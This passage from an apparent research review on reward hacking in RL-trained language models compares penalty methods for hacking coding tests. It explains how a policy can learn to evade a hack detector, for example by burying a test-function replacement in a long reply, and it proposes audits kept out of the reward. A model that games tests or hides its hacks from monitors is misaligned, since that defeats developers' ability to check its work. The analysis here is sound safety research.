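| Subtracting a penalty based on the score | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying the reward, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

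(The hacking rates are from tests with the loophole open, and the shares of problems solved are from tests with it closed.)

When trained without the loophole, the models solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent of the problems, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. It also did almost no harm when there was no loophole. This is surprising because with α = 2 the formula removes the whole reward from any honest solution with an above-average score.

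The paper says it takes the score from the last token of the prompt. That token is the same for every rollout in a group, so the score couldn't distinguish a hack from an honest attempt, and the results presumably came from a different measurement. Wu and Tang tested only two small models and one kind of loophole, and they didn't compare their method with probe-based penalties, which had eliminated hacking in Wong's similar setup.

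### When the detector becomes a proxy

Once a detector affects the reward, the policy can earn more by avoiding detection. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of programs that replace the test function openly and 20 per cent of those that bury the replacement in a long reply. With Wong's rewards, an open hack earns 0.65 points on average and a buried one earns 2.9. Training favours the buried version, so the share of flagged rollouts falls even if the number of hacks doesn't.

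Wong's runs contain some signs of this. Where the model ended up hacking, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, the replies grew much longer than usual, and the judge was worst at assessing long replies. But there were only a few such runs, and the model may not have learned to evade anything. Training on hacks may itself change how the model represents them, so that a probe built on the original model stops recognising them.

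*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns about evasion, and studies detectors in coding, medical chat and biography writing. A model might learn to evade Wu and Tang's score too. They found that the shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training or training with the loophole, but they don't report whether it changed when a high score lowered the model's reward.

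A low flag rate therefore can't show that a penalty has worked, so the developer needs an audit whose results are never used in the reward. If those results get worse while the flag rate falls, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but training again with the same detector is likely to favour the same evasion.
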